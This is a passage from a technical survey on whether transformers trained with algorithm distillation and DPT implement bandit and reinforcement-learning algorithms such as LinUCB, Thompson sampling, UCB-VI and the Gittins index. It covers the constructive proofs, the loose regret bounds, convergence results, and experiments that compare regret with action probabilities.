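The bound in Theorem 6 contains the term $\varepsilon$, the distance between the target algorithm and the best network in the class. Lin and colleagues construct networks to show that this distance can be small. They give explicit weights for a transformer and prove that a forward pass with those weights carries out a given algorithm to a stated accuracy. The proofs show that the architecture can compute the algorithm, and they give a sufficient number of layers and attention heads. They do not show that training would find those weights, which were chosen by hand. They also cannot settle whether a trained network follows UCB or Thompson sampling, since there is a construction for each.

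Lin and colleagues represent each step of a bandit task as two tokens, the vectors that a transformer processes. The first holds the feature vectors of the available arms, and the second holds the chosen arm's features and its reward. Each token also has entries for its position and blank entries for scratch space. An attention head forms a query vector from the current token and takes its inner product with a key vector from each token so far. It passes these products through a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and uses the results as weights to add up the tokens' value vectors. Most transformers use a softmax instead. Lin and colleagues chose the ReLU for technical reasons and expect both to work in practice. After each attention layer, a small feed-forward network processes every token separately.

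### LinUCB as gradient descent across layers

LinUCB's reward estimates use the ridge-regression vector $\hat w$, which minimises the squared prediction errors on past pulls plus a penalty $\lambda\|w\|^2$. Gradient descent approaches this minimum in small steps. With step size $\eta$, one step at time $t$ is

$$w\;\leftarrow\;w-\frac{\eta}{2t-1}\left(\sum_{j<t}\big(x_{a_j}^\top w-r_j\big)\,x_{a_j}+\lambda w\right),$$

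where $2t-1$ is the number of tokens so far. A single attention layer can perform this update. The first head's query contains $w$ and the number 1, and the key for pull $j$ contains $x_{a_j}$ and $-r_j$, so their inner product is the prediction error for that pull. The value vector is $-\eta x_{a_j}$, and adding up over the tokens gives the sum in the formula. Another head with the signs reversed restores the negative errors that the ReLU removed. One more head uses the position entries to make the current token attend only to itself, and supplies the penalty term.

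The twelve-pull record (6 successes in 10 pulls for arm A, 1 in 2 for arm B) shows why many layers are necessary. Suppose each arm has its own feature, with $\lambda=1$ and $\eta=1/2$. The ridge estimates are 6/11, or 0.55, for A and 1/3, or 0.33, for B. Starting from zero, A's estimate reaches 0.50 after ten layers, but B's reaches only 0.15 and takes about fifty layers to reach 0.32. B's estimate converges slowly because two pulls contribute little to the gradient, yet the scores of rarely tried arms matter most for exploration. In a longer task, the same two pulls make up a smaller share of the tokens, and the number of layers needed can grow in proportion to $T$.

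Accelerated gradient descent, which adds momentum from earlier steps, reduces the number of layers to about $\sqrt T$. The construction then needs a fourth attention head, and the feed-forward layer combines the new estimate with the previous one.

To compute the bonus, the transformer needs the vector $V^{-1}x_a$ for each arm, where $V=\lambda I+\sum_j x_{a_j}x_{a_j}^\top$, but not the full inverse of $V$. That vector minimizes another quadratic function, so the same kind of layers can find it, with four heads per arm in parallel. A short final block takes the inner products, computes the square root, adds the bonus to the estimate and divides by the temperature $\tau$. ReLU networks compute piecewise linear functions, so they can only approximate the square root, and a closer approximation requires a wider layer.

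Theorem 8 puts these parts together. For any small $\varepsilon$, there is a transformer with about $\sqrt T$ layers, ignoring logarithmic factors, and at most four heads per arm, such that

$$\left|\log p_{\text{soft LinUCB}}(a\mid D)-\log p_\theta(a\mid D)\right|\le\varepsilon$$

for every arm at every step. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, each of the network's action probabilities is within about 1% of soft LinUCB's. The theorem assumes bounded features and noise but does not restrict which arms the history contains, so it also covers histories that LinUCB would be very unlikely to produce.

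The phrase "about $\sqrt T$ layers" leaves out large factors, which the proof gives in an explicit formula. Lin and colleagues' own linear-bandit experiment used 200 pulls, five feature dimensions with values between −1 and 1, and $\lambda=1$. For these settings, with the noise's standard deviation of 1.5 standing in for its bound, the formula gives about 2,000 layers to get the ridge estimate to within 0.01, and about 1,300 more for the bonuses. The network they trained had eight layers, so it cannot have been running the construction at that depth, yet its regret came close to LinUCB's. Perhaps a few well-chosen steps are enough on typical tasks, since the formula covers the worst case, or perhaps the network computes its probabilities in some other way.

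### A matrix square root for Thompson sampling

For Thompson sampling, Lin and colleagues assume a Gaussian prior on the unknown parameter vector of a linear bandit and Gaussian noise in the rewards. The posterior is then also Gaussian. Its mean $\mu$ is a ridge-regression estimate, which the layers described above can already compute, and its covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes the remaining uncertainty. If $z$ is a vector of independent standard normal numbers, a posterior draw has the form $\mu+\Sigma^{1/2}z$, and arm $a$'s score under that draw is

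$$x_a^\top\mu+\big(\Sigma^{1/2}x_a\big)^\top z.$$

The transformer has to output the probability that each arm's score is the highest over all possible draws of $z$. With two arms, this is the normal distribution function evaluated at

$$\frac{(x_A-x_B)^\top\mu}{\big\|\Sigma^{1/2}(x_A-x_B)\big\|}.$$

With more arms there is generally no simple formula, and the network has to approximate the probabilities.

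The new ingredient is the matrix square root, which Lin and colleagues compute by Padé approximation. This method replaces a function with a ratio of polynomials. The simplest version for a square root is

$$\sqrt{1+x}\approx\frac{1+\tfrac34x}{1+\tfrac14x},$$

which gives 1.400 for $\sqrt2$ instead of 1.414. The next version gives 1.4138. When $x$ is a matrix, dividing by the denominator means solving a system of linear equations, which a transformer can do with the same gradient-descent layers as for LinUCB's bonus. A more accurate square root needs more of these systems, but a transformer with enough heads can solve them side by side.

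Theorem 10 again needs about $\sqrt T$ layers, but the number of heads now grows as $AT^{1/4}$, where $A$ is the number of actions. With high probability over the task and the history, whichever algorithm collected the data,

$$\log p_{\mathrm{TS}}(a\mid D)-\log p_\theta(a\mid D)\le\varepsilon$$

for every arm at every step. Although the inequality has only one side, it limits errors in both directions. No arm gets less than $e^{-\varepsilon}$ times its Thompson-sampling probability, and since the probabilities sum to 1, the total variation distance is at most $1-e^{-\varepsilon}$. At $\varepsilon=0.01$ that is just under 0.01.

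This theorem is weaker than the one for LinUCB because the network may be wrong on a small set of histories. It also needs two extra technical assumptions, whose constants affect the size of the network. The theorem is for Gaussian rewards, so it doesn't directly cover success-or-failure bandits like the twelve-pull example.

### Planning in MDPs and games

UCB-VI, short for upper-confidence-bound value iteration, extends optimistic exploration to MDPs with a finite number of states. The agent counts how often each action in each state led to each next state and uses the counts to estimate the transition probabilities $\hat P$. Before each episode it plans backwards from the last step. At step $h$, it scores action $a$ in state $s$ as

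$$Q_h(s,a)=r_h(s,a)+b_h(s,a)+\sum_{s'}\hat P_h(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{h+1}(s'),$$

where $b_h$ is a bonus that shrinks as the agent tries the action more often in that state, and $V_{h+1}(s')$ is the best score available from the next state. (The full algorithm also caps the scores at the highest possible return.) A bonus for a rarely tried action late in the episode therefore raises the scores of earlier actions that lead there.

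For episodes of $H$ steps, Theorem 12 gives a transformer with $2H+8$ layers whose action probabilities exactly equal those of soft UCB-VI. The first layers collect and count the data. *Transformers as Game Players* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reuses this part of the proof. Two layers copy each state, action and reward into a single token, and two more count the visits to each state. The $2H$ term would then correspond to two layers for each step of backward planning.

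The network's depth does not grow with the number of episodes $K$, but the network is very wide. For $S$ states, $A$ actions and episodes of $H$ steps, each token has on the order of $HS^2A$ entries, and the feed-forward layers have on the order of $K^2HS^2A$ units. Dark Room has 100 squares, episodes of 100 steps and at least four actions, so the network would need 208 layers and around four million entries per token. The DPT that Lee and colleagues trained on bandits had 32 entries per token.

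UCB-VI suits transformers because the agent can recompute everything from the raw history at each step, and attention gives every token access to that history. In *Transformers as Game Players*, Shi and colleagues also built transformers for two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, and compared two algorithms, VI-ULCB and V-learning. VI-ULCB controls both players and, like UCB-VI, plans with an estimated model of the game. In V-learning, each player updates its policy with methods from adversarial bandits, without seeing the opponent's actions or building a model. The V-learning construction needs a number of layers proportional to the total number of steps in all episodes, because each value depends on the previous one. Bandit UCB and Thompson sampling are easy by comparison, since both depend only on each arm's pull count and total reward.

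*Transformers in the Dark* (2026) also studies exploration. Its constructions search an unknown space using bandit feedback and rely on hard attention, in which each token attends only to the best match. Softmax attention can approximate this as closely as desired if the weights make the differences between scores large enough.

### The regret bounds, with an experiment's numbers put in

Lin and colleagues' guarantee for trained networks does not require training to find the constructed weights. It needs only the existence of a good network, because the network with the highest likelihood on the training data must then fit those data at least as well. Theorem 6 turns that into a guarantee about behaviour. For an AD model trained on $n$ histories from soft LinUCB, Theorem 9 bounds the expected regret, with probability at least $1-\delta$, by a constant times

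$$d\sqrt T\log T\;+\;T^2\sqrt{\frac{\log(\mathcal N T/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The first term is LinUCB's regret bound, where $d$ is the number of feature dimensions. The second, the imitation term, bounds the regret added by learning from finitely many examples, and it depends on $\mathcal N$, the size of the class of networks. Theorems 11 and 13 have the same form. For DPT, the imitation term also contains the factor $\sqrt{\mathcal R}$, where $\mathcal R$ is the distribution ratio.

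| Theorem | Target algorithm and training method | Target's own regret bound | $\log\mathcal N$, without constants and logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Soft LinUCB, AD | $d\sqrt T\log T$ | $T^{3.5}d^2A^3$ |
| 11 | Thompson sampling, DPT | $d\sqrt T\log(Td)$ | $T^{5/4}A^2d\,(M_0+A\sqrt T\,d)$ |
| 13 | Soft UCB-VI, AD | $H^2\sqrt{SAK}+H^3S^2A$ | $H^4S^4A^3(K^2+HS^2A)$ |

Here $M_0$ is one of the constants from the extra assumptions of Theorem 10.

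The linear-bandit experiment had $T=200$, $d=5$, $A=10$ and $n=100{,}000$. With all constants and logarithms left out, $\log\mathcal N$ is about $200^{3.5}\times25\times1{,}000$, or $2.8\times10^{12}$. The imitation term is then

$$200^2\times\sqrt{\frac{2.8\times10^{12}}{10^5}}\approx2\times10^8.$$

This is an order-of-magnitude calculation, but the result is far too large for the missing factors to matter. Rewards in that experiment average between −5 and 5, so even an agent that always picked the worst arm could not lose more than 10 per step, or 2,000 in total. The bound is about 100,000 times higher, so it puts no useful limit on the trained network's regret. Reducing the imitation term to the size of $d\sqrt T$, about 70, would take around $10^{18}$ training histories.

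Much of the excess comes from the accuracy that Theorem 9 requires of the constructed network. It sets $\varepsilon=1/T^3$, which is one part in eight million at $T=200$, and by the same rough count this requires feed-forward layers more than three million units wide. The network in the experiment was far smaller. If its feed-forward layers were four times as wide as its 32-entry tokens, as is usual for this type of model, the general formula for the size of a network class gives an imitation term of about 90,000, which is still over 40 times the largest possible regret. For such a small network, Theorem 8 also no longer guarantees that any setting of the weights comes close to LinUCB. The bounds establish that regret approaches the source's as the number of histories grows without limit, but they don't explain why the experiment worked with 100,000.

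### Proofs about training

Few theorems address which weights training reaches, and most of those concern estimating values rather than choosing actions. The usual setting is a Markov reward process, which is an MDP with a fixed policy. The network receives a record of states and rewards and estimates the total future reward from a given state. Temporal-difference (TD) learning does this by repeatedly moving the estimate for each state towards the reward that followed plus the estimate for the next state. In 2025, Wang and colleagues constructed attention weights that perform this update. For a single layer, they also proved that these weights belong to an invariant set: if training reaches the set, the expected training updates keep the weights in it.

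*Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to many layers with shared weights. Its training loss measures how much another TD update would change the network's estimates. The loss is never negative, and the constructed weights bring it to zero as the number of layers goes to infinity, so they are a global minimum. *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought* (2026) proves a similar result for a finite set of recorded trajectories, with a network that repeats its update over a growing number of chain-of-thought steps and feeds its intermediate results back into its input. *Beyond Linear Attention* (2026) proves the global-minimum result for a form of TD learning computed with softmax attention, which brings the theory closer to the transformers in use. That proof takes the context length to infinity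 first, then the depth.

The theorems prove less than the word "emergence" in these titles suggests. All three proofs concern a global minimum of the training loss, but none shows that gradient descent reaches it. The minimum also may not be unique, because any other weights that reach the same final estimates by a different method would have zero loss too. The two 2026 proofs also restrict the trainable weights to a sparse pattern chosen in advance. Because the policy is fixed, the network doesn't choose actions, so these results don't directly address UCB or Thompson sampling.

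Liang and Lai (2026), in *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, go further on both counts. Their networks update a policy, and they prove that training converges, which they call the first such guarantee for in-context reinforcement learning. One of their algorithms is SARSA, which estimates the value of each state-action pair as $w^\top\phi(s,a)$, where $\phi$ is a known feature vector. After $n$ steps, it updates the weights by

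$$w\leftarrow w+\frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\delta_i\,\phi(s_i,a_i),\qquad \delta_i=r_{i+1}+\gamma w^\top\phi(s_{i+1},a_{i+1})-w^\top\phi(s_i,a_i),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. One attention layer without a softmax can do this exactly. Its query is $(-w,w,1)$, and the entry for step $i$ contains the current features, the discounted next features and the reward, so the inner product is the error $\delta_i$. The value part of the layer then multiplies each error by $\alpha\phi(s_i,a_i)$ and averages. Liang and Lai have a similar construction for actor-critic, which learns a policy and a value estimate together.

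They train the layer to reproduce SARSA's updates. The correct weights form a continuous family, because doubling one matrix and halving the other leaves the output unchanged. They prove in Theorem 3.2 that if training starts close enough to this family, the loss falls exponentially and the weights converge to one of its members. The proof treats training as gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. It assumes that certain blocks of the weights start at zero and that the training tasks are varied enough for errors in the weights to raise the loss.

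Liang and Lai's experiments went beyond the theorem's starting conditions by giving the remaining blocks small random weights. They trained on 5,000 random MDPs with nine states and four actions. The cosine similarity between the learned and constructed blocks reached 1.000 for both algorithms, and on 100 new MDPs the returns closely followed those of the original algorithms. Two ReLU heads also matched SARSA, but a single ReLU head or a single softmax head did not. For actor-critic, the researchers had computed part of the policy gradient beforehand and supplied it as input. When they supplied the raw features instead, the network no longer recovered the exact update.

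This is strong evidence that training can find a known algorithm when the task nearly specifies it. The labels are the algorithm's own parameter updates, and the architecture has just enough structure to compute them. AD and DPT networks are trained with only actions as labels, so they have to learn any internal estimates without direct supervision.

Liang and Lai's network also leaves exploration to a separate program. The network outputs the new $w$, and the program chooses the actions. In the SARSA experiments the program is $\varepsilon$-greedy with $\varepsilon=0.1$, so with four actions the highest-valued one has a probability of 0.925 and each of the others 0.025. Anyone who knows $w$ and the features can compute these probabilities exactly, but only because the researchers wrote the exploration rule.

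## Experiments that compare reward and regret

Most experiments on AD and DPT compare the trained network's reward or regret with that of known algorithms. A clear difference in expected regret can rule out an algorithm, but equal regret is much weaker evidence that the network implements it.

### Bandits with similar regret curves

Laskin and colleagues scored agents in a ten-armed bandit experiment on a scale where 0 is the reward of random pulls and 1 is the reward of UCB, the source algorithm. AD learned reliably in new tasks and scored nearly as well as UCB even after the researchers moved the good arms from odd to even positions.

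They also trained a baseline transformer, which they named expert distillation, only on expert behaviour. It beat random pulls in tasks like those in training but did not reliably learn which arm was good. The training loss may explain this, because it rewards imitation. If an expert always pulls the best arm, its records never show it switching arms, so the ideal imitator guesses an arm at the first step and repeats it regardless of the rewards. Its first guess would still be better than random, because the good arm was usually odd-numbered.

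Lee and colleagues tested their five-armed DPT on 200 new tasks of 500 pulls each. Its regret was about the same as that of UCB and Thompson sampling, even though its training labels contained no exploration. But UCB and Thompson sampling also had similar regret to each other, so the comparison cannot show which of them the network was closer to, or whether it followed either.

### Training labels and the resulting regret curve

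In a more informative comparison, Lin and colleagues trained the same eight-layer architecture in two ways on five-armed bandits with 0/1 rewards and success rates drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The network trained with AD on UCB histories exactly matched UCB's curves for both regret and suboptimality (the expected loss at each step) over 200 pulls.

The DPT-trained network learned from an equal mix of random and Thompson-sampling histories. Its regret followed Thompson sampling's, although UCB did better in these tasks, so the network had not simply found the best available exploration rule. Each network's regret followed that of the algorithm its training loss should produce. Because the networks had the same architecture and tasks, the difference in their regret must come from the training data and labels.

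These curves rule out some alternatives. The DPT-trained network cannot have the same action probabilities as this version of UCB, because the two had different regret. It also cannot be choosing greedily after one pull of each arm, because that rule had lower regret than the others early on but its regret per step never fell to zero. The curves do not rule out the many rules that were not plotted.

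In the linear-bandit experiment, the AD network's regret came close to LinUCB's, and Lin and colleagues attribute the small remaining gap to the network's limited size. The network also beat Thompson sampling, but that sampler was at a disadvantage because its Gaussian prior was centred on zero, while each component of the true parameter vector was between 0 and 1. The result is therefore weak evidence about how the network compares with a Thompson sampler that has the right prior.

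Lee and colleagues tested DPT on linear bandits with ten arms, whose two-dimensional features stayed the same in every task. They trained it on a million examples labelled with the best arm, using histories collected by a Thompson sampler that ignored the features. DPT never received the features as input, but its regret was far below the sampler's and nearly as low as that of LinUCB, which did receive them.

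This shows that the network had learned how the arms were related, but not that it had learned LinUCB. The ideal DPT for these data is a Thompson sampler with a prior over linear tasks, which Lee and colleagues did not include among their baselines. A network that followed that sampler perfectly might well have produced the same plot.

### Equal regret from different choices

Different rules can have exactly equal regret, even in a two-armed bandit with only two pulls. Suppose each arm's success rate is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the agent pulls arm A first. A's chance of success on the next pull is then 2/3 if the first pull succeeded and 1/3 if it failed. Arm B's chance is 1/2 in both cases because it is untried.

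Thompson sampling stays with A with probability 2/3 after a success and 1/3 after a failure. Another agent could toss a biased coin before the second pull. With probability 2/3 it would follow UCB1, which always pulls the untried arm, and with probability 1/3 it would stay with A after a success and switch after a failure.

| Result of first pull | Thompson sampling stays with A | Coin-tossing agent stays with A | Expected reward of second pull, Thompson sampling | Expected reward of second pull, coin-tossing agent |
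|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 2/3 | 1/3 | 11/18 | 10/18 |
| Failure | 1/3 | 0 | 8/18 | 9/18 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/6 | 19/36 | 19/36 |

The coin-tossing agent earns less expected reward than Thompson sampling after a success, because it switches arms more often, and more by the same amount after a failure, because it always switches. The two agents therefore have equal expected regret at each step, totalling 11/36 after two pulls. However, the total variation distance between their action probabilities is 1/3 after either result, so the Thompson-sampling formula would mispredict the coin-tossing agent's probability of choosing each arm by 1/3.

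Equal regret over any number of pulls can also hide a much larger difference in two rules' choices. If one rule always starts with arm A, a copy with the arm labels swapped always starts with arm B, so their first choices never agree. Their average regret curves are still identical for the whole task if the task distribution treats the two arms alike. Separate regret curves for tasks where A is better and tasks where B is better would reveal this particular difference, but researchers usually publish the average over all tasks.

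Measured regret also has sampling error. Lee and colleagues averaged their bandit results over 200 tasks, and Lin and colleagues repeated each simulation 500 times. Sampling error can hide small differences in regret. It can also hide large differences in choice probabilities if they occur only when the arms have nearly equal mean rewards, because choosing the wrong arm then adds almost no regret.

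### Choosing from a fixed record

The same difficulty arises offline, where the agent receives a finished record of pulls and chooses one arm. Lee and colleagues measured the gap between the true means of the chosen arm and the best arm. When the records resembled those in training, DPT did better than greedy choice and about as well as Thompson sampling.

It also did better than a lower-confidence-bound (LCB) rule, which reverses the logic of UCB by subtracting the bonus:

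$$\ell_a=\hat\mu_a-\sqrt{1/n_a}.$$

LCB avoids arms with few pulls, which is sensible when a competent person or program collected the data, because those arms are probably worse. In these records the favoured arm was random, so rarely pulled arms were no worse than the others and avoiding them had no benefit.

Lee and colleagues then trained a second network, DPT-Exp, on expert-biased records. They tested both networks on new records ranging from entirely random pulls to pulls of the best arm only. DPT-Exp performed much like LCB, while the original DPT still performed much like Thompson sampling. The networks had the same architecture and labelling method, so changing how the training records were collected was enough to move the network from a rule like Thompson sampling towards one like LCB.

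A network can perform like LCB and still choose different arms. For example, if arm A has 6 successes in 10 pulls, as before, and arm B has succeeded on both of its 2 pulls, LCB scores A at 0.284 and B at 0.293, so it narrowly picks B. The ideal network for the earlier expert-biased collector, which gave the best arm 75% of the pulls, strongly prefers A. The rewards alone favour B by 10 to 3, but the pull counts favour A by 6,561 to 1, so the network gives A a probability of 0.9995.

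The two rules agree on many records because both tend to favour arms with many pulls. LCB does so because it penalises uncertainty, which is higher for arms with few pulls, but this penalty shrinks as the record grows. The ideal network favours these arms because each extra pull is evidence of what the collector knew, and that evidence gets stronger as the record grows. Averaging a test score over ordinary records can easily hide this difference.

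### Reinforcement learning and the Gittins index

AD and DPT use supervised labels, which determine a particular ideal algorithm. Petrov, Vyas and Janson (2024), in *Transformers can reinforcement learn to approximate Gittins Index*, trained transformers by reinforcement learning instead. The network pulled arms in simulated bandits without labels from an expert or another algorithm, and training increased the probability of choices that led to higher discounted reward.

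The ideal model for this objective is neither UCB nor Thompson sampling. It is the rule with the highest expected discounted reward over the training tasks. For independent arms and an unlimited number of steps, that rule is to pull the arm with the highest Gittins index,

$$G_a=\sup_{\tau\ge 1}\frac{\mathbb E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}\gamma^t r_t\right]}{\mathbb E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}\gamma^t\right]},$$

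where $r_t$ are the rewards from repeatedly pulling arm $a$, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\tau$ is a stopping time, meaning a plan for when to give up on the arm based on its results so far. The index is the fixed payment per step that would be exactly as attractive as playing the arm with the option to stop. It is higher than the arm's expected success rate because the player can continue after good results and quit after bad ones.

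With $\gamma=0.9$ and a uniform prior, an untried arm has an expected success rate of 0.5 but a Gittins index of about 0.70. One success raises the index to about 0.80, and one failure lowers it to about 0.50. After a first success with A, the Gittins rule therefore always stays with A, while UCB1 always switches to B and Thompson sampling switches a third of the time, so the choices after one pull are enough to distinguish the three.

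Petrov and colleagues used a transformer with six layers and about half a million parameters. Most of their tests used bandits with 0/1 rewards and uniform success rates. The average numbers of successes, without discounting, include:

| Pulls | Arms | Thompson sampling | Gittins index | Ordinary transformer | Symmetrised transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 5.7 | 6.6 | 6.3 | 6.6 |
| 100 | 5 | 74.7 | 78.3 | 77.8 | 78.4 |
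| 100 | 10 | 76.7 | 82.8 | 80.7 | 83.5 |
| 100 | 50 | 64.5 | 85.2 | 81.2 | 84.5 |

The ordinary transformer clearly beat Thompson sampling but usually did somewhat worse than the Gittins rule. Petrov and colleagues traced this gap to a bias towards particular arms. The arm labels carry no information in these tasks, so swapping two arms in the history should swap their output probabilities, but in the trained network it did not.

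They tried two remedies. The first, the symmetrised transformer in the last column, runs the network on several relabelled copies of the history, changes the labels in the outputs back and averages the results. The second adds a penalty for asymmetry to the training loss and leaves the network unchanged. With 100 pulls, the penalty raised the score to 83.1 for ten arms, but it did not help with fifty arms, where training became unstable.

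They take the success of the penalty as evidence that an ordinary transformer can approximate the Gittins rule. The totals alone show only that an ordinary transformer can earn about as much reward as the rule does. With ten arms, the symmetrised network scored slightly higher than the Gittins rule. This is possible because the Gittins rule is optimal for discounted reward, whereas the table counts every success equally. SNAIL, an earlier network with a different architecture, also averaged 83.5 in this setting, but the matching averages don't show whether the two networks make the same choices.

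Petrov and colleagues did also compare individual choices, for bandits with two arms. At each step they gave the Gittins rule the same history as the network and recorded whether the two chose the same arm. If $a_t$ is the network's choice and $g_t$ the Gittins choice, their difference score is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\,\mathbf 1(a_t\ne g_t),$$

which adds up the disagreements and gives less weight to later ones. They divided the possible pairs of success rates into a 7 by 7 grid and averaged 250 runs in each cell. The ordinary transformer disagreed with the Gittins rule much more often when one particular arm was the better one. This is the kind of bias that an average over all tasks can hide. The symmetrised transformer matched the Gittins choices much more closely, and its errors did not depend on which arm was better.

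This is better evidence about the algorithm than the totals, but the score has limits. At $\gamma=0.9$, a disagreement after fifty steps adds only about 0.005, so the score barely reflects late choices. It also records which arms were sampled, not the probabilities of choosing them.

Disagreements were most common when both arms had low success rates. Petrov and colleagues suspected that the network was choosing too randomly, but when they made it always take its most probable action, the scores fell only slightly and the pattern remained. Ties may explain part of the pattern. After one failure on each arm, the two Gittins indices are equal and either choice is optimal, yet the score counts a disagreement whenever the network and the Gittins program break the tie differently. Poor arms produce many such histories. In bandits with good arms, both agents tend to find a successful arm early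 and keep choosing it.

### Learning faster than the source algorithm

Navigation tasks provided most of the early evidence for AD. Laskin and colleagues used a 9 by 9 version of Dark Room with 20-step episodes, and a harder 17 by 17 version that gave a single reward for reaching the goal. In Dark Key-to-Door, the agent had to find an invisible key and then an invisible door. Each could be in any of 81 squares, which gives 6,561 tasks. In Watermaze, the agent searched a three-dimensional room for a hidden platform, using only images of what was in front of it.

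The source algorithm for the grid worlds was A3C with 100 parallel actors. For Watermaze, it was a version of DQN, which learns the value of each action, with 16 actors and 4,000 recorded learning histories. The AD transformer improved over successive episodes in all of these environments without weight updates. In the grid worlds, it reached the same final level as RL², a recurrent network trained by reinforcement learning to collect reward over several episodes. In Watermaze, it came within 13% of RL²'s level.

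The transformer also needed far less experience than its source, although the source eventually performed slightly better. Laskin and colleagues explain this efficiency by how they saved the data. All 100 actors contribute to the policy's improvement, but each actor's history is saved separately. Each saved history therefore shows a policy improving faster than one actor's experience could account for, and the transformer learns to reproduce that pace.

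They got a similar speed-up with one actor. They ran A3C for 2,000 episodes on each of 2,048 Key-to-Door tasks and kept every tenth episode, which shortened each history to 200 episodes. An AD transformer trained on these histories learned much faster than A3C.

This speed-up is useful, but it makes the transformer harder to predict. After ten episodes in a new task, the transformer might act as A3C would after a hundred. If we ran A3C on the transformer's own history and used the resulting policy as the prediction, we would expect a far less skilled agent. The transformer was distilled from A3C's training data, but that alone does not make A3C a usable reference algorithm.

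The researchers also tested which conditions in-context learning depends on:

- *Learning histories.* Expert distillation failed to improve in most of these tasks. It had trained only on skilled behaviour, so it had no examples of how to search for an unknown goal. It improved slightly in Key-to-Door, where random starting positions sometimes put the agent near the key.
- *Context length.* The first signs of learning appeared when the context was about as long as one episode, though near-optimal learning needed more.
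- *Number of training tasks.* In Key-to-Door, transformers trained on 1, 9 or 18 tasks did not improve at all in new ones. Those trained on 37, 75 or 151 tasks improved a little, and the best results came from 1,212 and 2,424 tasks.

By contrast, every transformer size tested learned in context, although larger ones did better. A recurrent network also learned, but less well than the transformer.

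DPT's results show that the first condition is specific to AD's training method. In Dark Room, Lee and colleagues trained DPT on histories of random movement, which contain no learning progress. They used 80 of the 100 squares in their larger room as training goals and tested on the other 20. Given one episode of random movement with an average reward of 1.1, DPT earned 61.5 in its own episode. When it started without data, it found the goals faster than AD on average and finished with a higher return than RL².

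AD may have done worse in that comparison partly because of its short context. Lee and colleagues gave it 100 steps, which is one episode in their version of the task, while Laskin and colleagues found that AD needed two to four episodes. DPT had the same limit, so the comparison was fair in that respect, but it does not show how AD would do with the longer context it was designed for.

### A search heuristic with a similar learning curve

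A narrow heuristic, simpler than a general reinforcement-learning algorithm, could explain a rising learning curve in a navigation task. All tasks in Dark Room have the same layout, moves and kind of reward, and only the goal square changes. A network could therefore do well by searching squares that have not yet given a reward and, once one does, going straight back to it in every later episode.

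This heuristic would even produce a smooth learning curve. Suppose the agent checks 16 new squares of the 81 in each episode. In each task, its return jumps from almost nothing to nearly the maximum once it finds the goal. But it finds the goal in the first episode in about a fifth of tasks, in the second episode in another fifth, and so on. The average return over tasks therefore climbs steadily for about five episodes, as if the policy were gradually improving.

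The best replies to this objection come from the other experiments of Laskin and colleagues. In Key-to-Door, the transformer did nearly optimally on mostly unseen combinations of key and door, so it had not just memorised the training tasks. When the researchers filled its context with episodes from a half-trained A3C agent, it improved from that level until it was close to optimal, while expert distillation mostly maintained the level it was given. The bandit has no map to search, yet AD still found the good arms after they had moved to positions that were rarely good in training.

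These results are evidence against memorised goals and simple imitation, but slightly richer heuristics are consistent with most of them. An agent that remembers two rewarded squares and visits them in order would solve Key-to-Door. An agent that takes the shortest path to any square that has paid a reward would improve on a half-trained agent's wandering route. The bandit result is harder to explain this way, but it comes from a separate network trained on UCB histories, so it cannot show what the Dark Room network learned.

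Another reply is that the heuristic is itself a form of in-context reinforcement learning. This is true under Run and Ding's definition, but it doesn't support the stronger claim that the network has acquired its source's learning algorithm or one that would work in very different tasks.

The two explanations predict different actions after some histories. Suppose a room contains a small reward near the start and a larger one further away, and the agent finds the small one first. The search heuristic returns to the small reward in every later episode, whereas an algorithm that keeps exploring will sometimes look elsewhere and may find the larger one. The navigation tasks of Laskin and colleagues gave a reward of only 0 or 1 at each step, so this situation never arose.

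## Experiments that test the action probabilities

Two agents can earn the same reward with different choices, so researchers testing whether a network follows Thompson sampling have to look at the probability it gives each action. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) assumes that a pretrained network's decisions are posterior sampling, based on a theorem by Lee and colleagues, but that theorem is about an ideally trained DPT. Chen and colleagues tested DPT networks they had trained in the ordinary way and concluded that these may not be posterior samplers.

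Chen and colleagues gave the network and a Thompson sampler the same history and measured the total variation distance between their action probabilities. This distance depends on the sampler's prior, so an exact posterior sampler with a slightly different prior would fail the test. Chen and colleagues also derived two conditions that a posterior sampler must meet whatever its prior.

### Same counts and totals, same probabilities

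Suppose each reward depends only on the pulled arm and the unknown task. The likelihood of a history is then a product with one factor per reward, and reordering the pulls leaves the product unchanged. For 0/1 rewards with success rates $p_a$, it is

$$\prod_a p_a^{s_a}(1-p_a)^{n_a-s_a},$$

where $n_a$ is the number of pulls of arm $a$ and $s_a$ is its total reward. The posterior therefore depends only on counts and totals, and so does any posterior sampler's action distribution. Chen and colleagues call this condition sufficient-statistic invariance. It also holds for Gaussian rewards with a known noise level. In linear bandits, where arm $a$ has features $x_a$, the corresponding statistics are $\sum_a n_a x_ax_a^\top$ and $\sum_a s_a x_a$.

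In an example record, arm A has 6 successes in 10 pulls and arm B has 1 in 2. Sorting the record by reward puts the five failures first and the seven successes last. Thompson sampling with uniform priors chooses arm A with probability 8/13 whether or not the record is sorted. A network that gave recent rewards more weight would usually choose arm A with different probabilities in the two orders.

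### No drift on average

The other condition concerns imagined futures. A posterior sampler has its own predictions about what each arm will pay. If it generates further pulls and rewards from those predictions, its action probabilities will change along each imagined continuation, but their average over all continuations has to equal the current probabilities:

$$\mathbb E\left[\pi(a\mid D_{n+m})\mid D_n\right]=\pi(a\mid D_n).$$

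Here $D_n$ is the current history and $m$ is the number of imagined pulls. A sequence with this property is a martingale. The property holds because the sampler's probability for arm $a$ is always its current expectation of a fixed quantity, the probability of choosing $a$ given the true task. Averaging a later expectation over the possible outcomes in between gives the current expectation.

Suppose two arms, A and B, have uniform priors on their success rates. If A has succeeded on its only pull and B has not been pulled, Thompson sampling chooses A with probability 2/3.

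| Imagined next pull | Predicted chance of success | Probability of A after success | Probability of A after failure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2/3 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| B | 1/2 | 1/2 | 5/6 | 2/3 |

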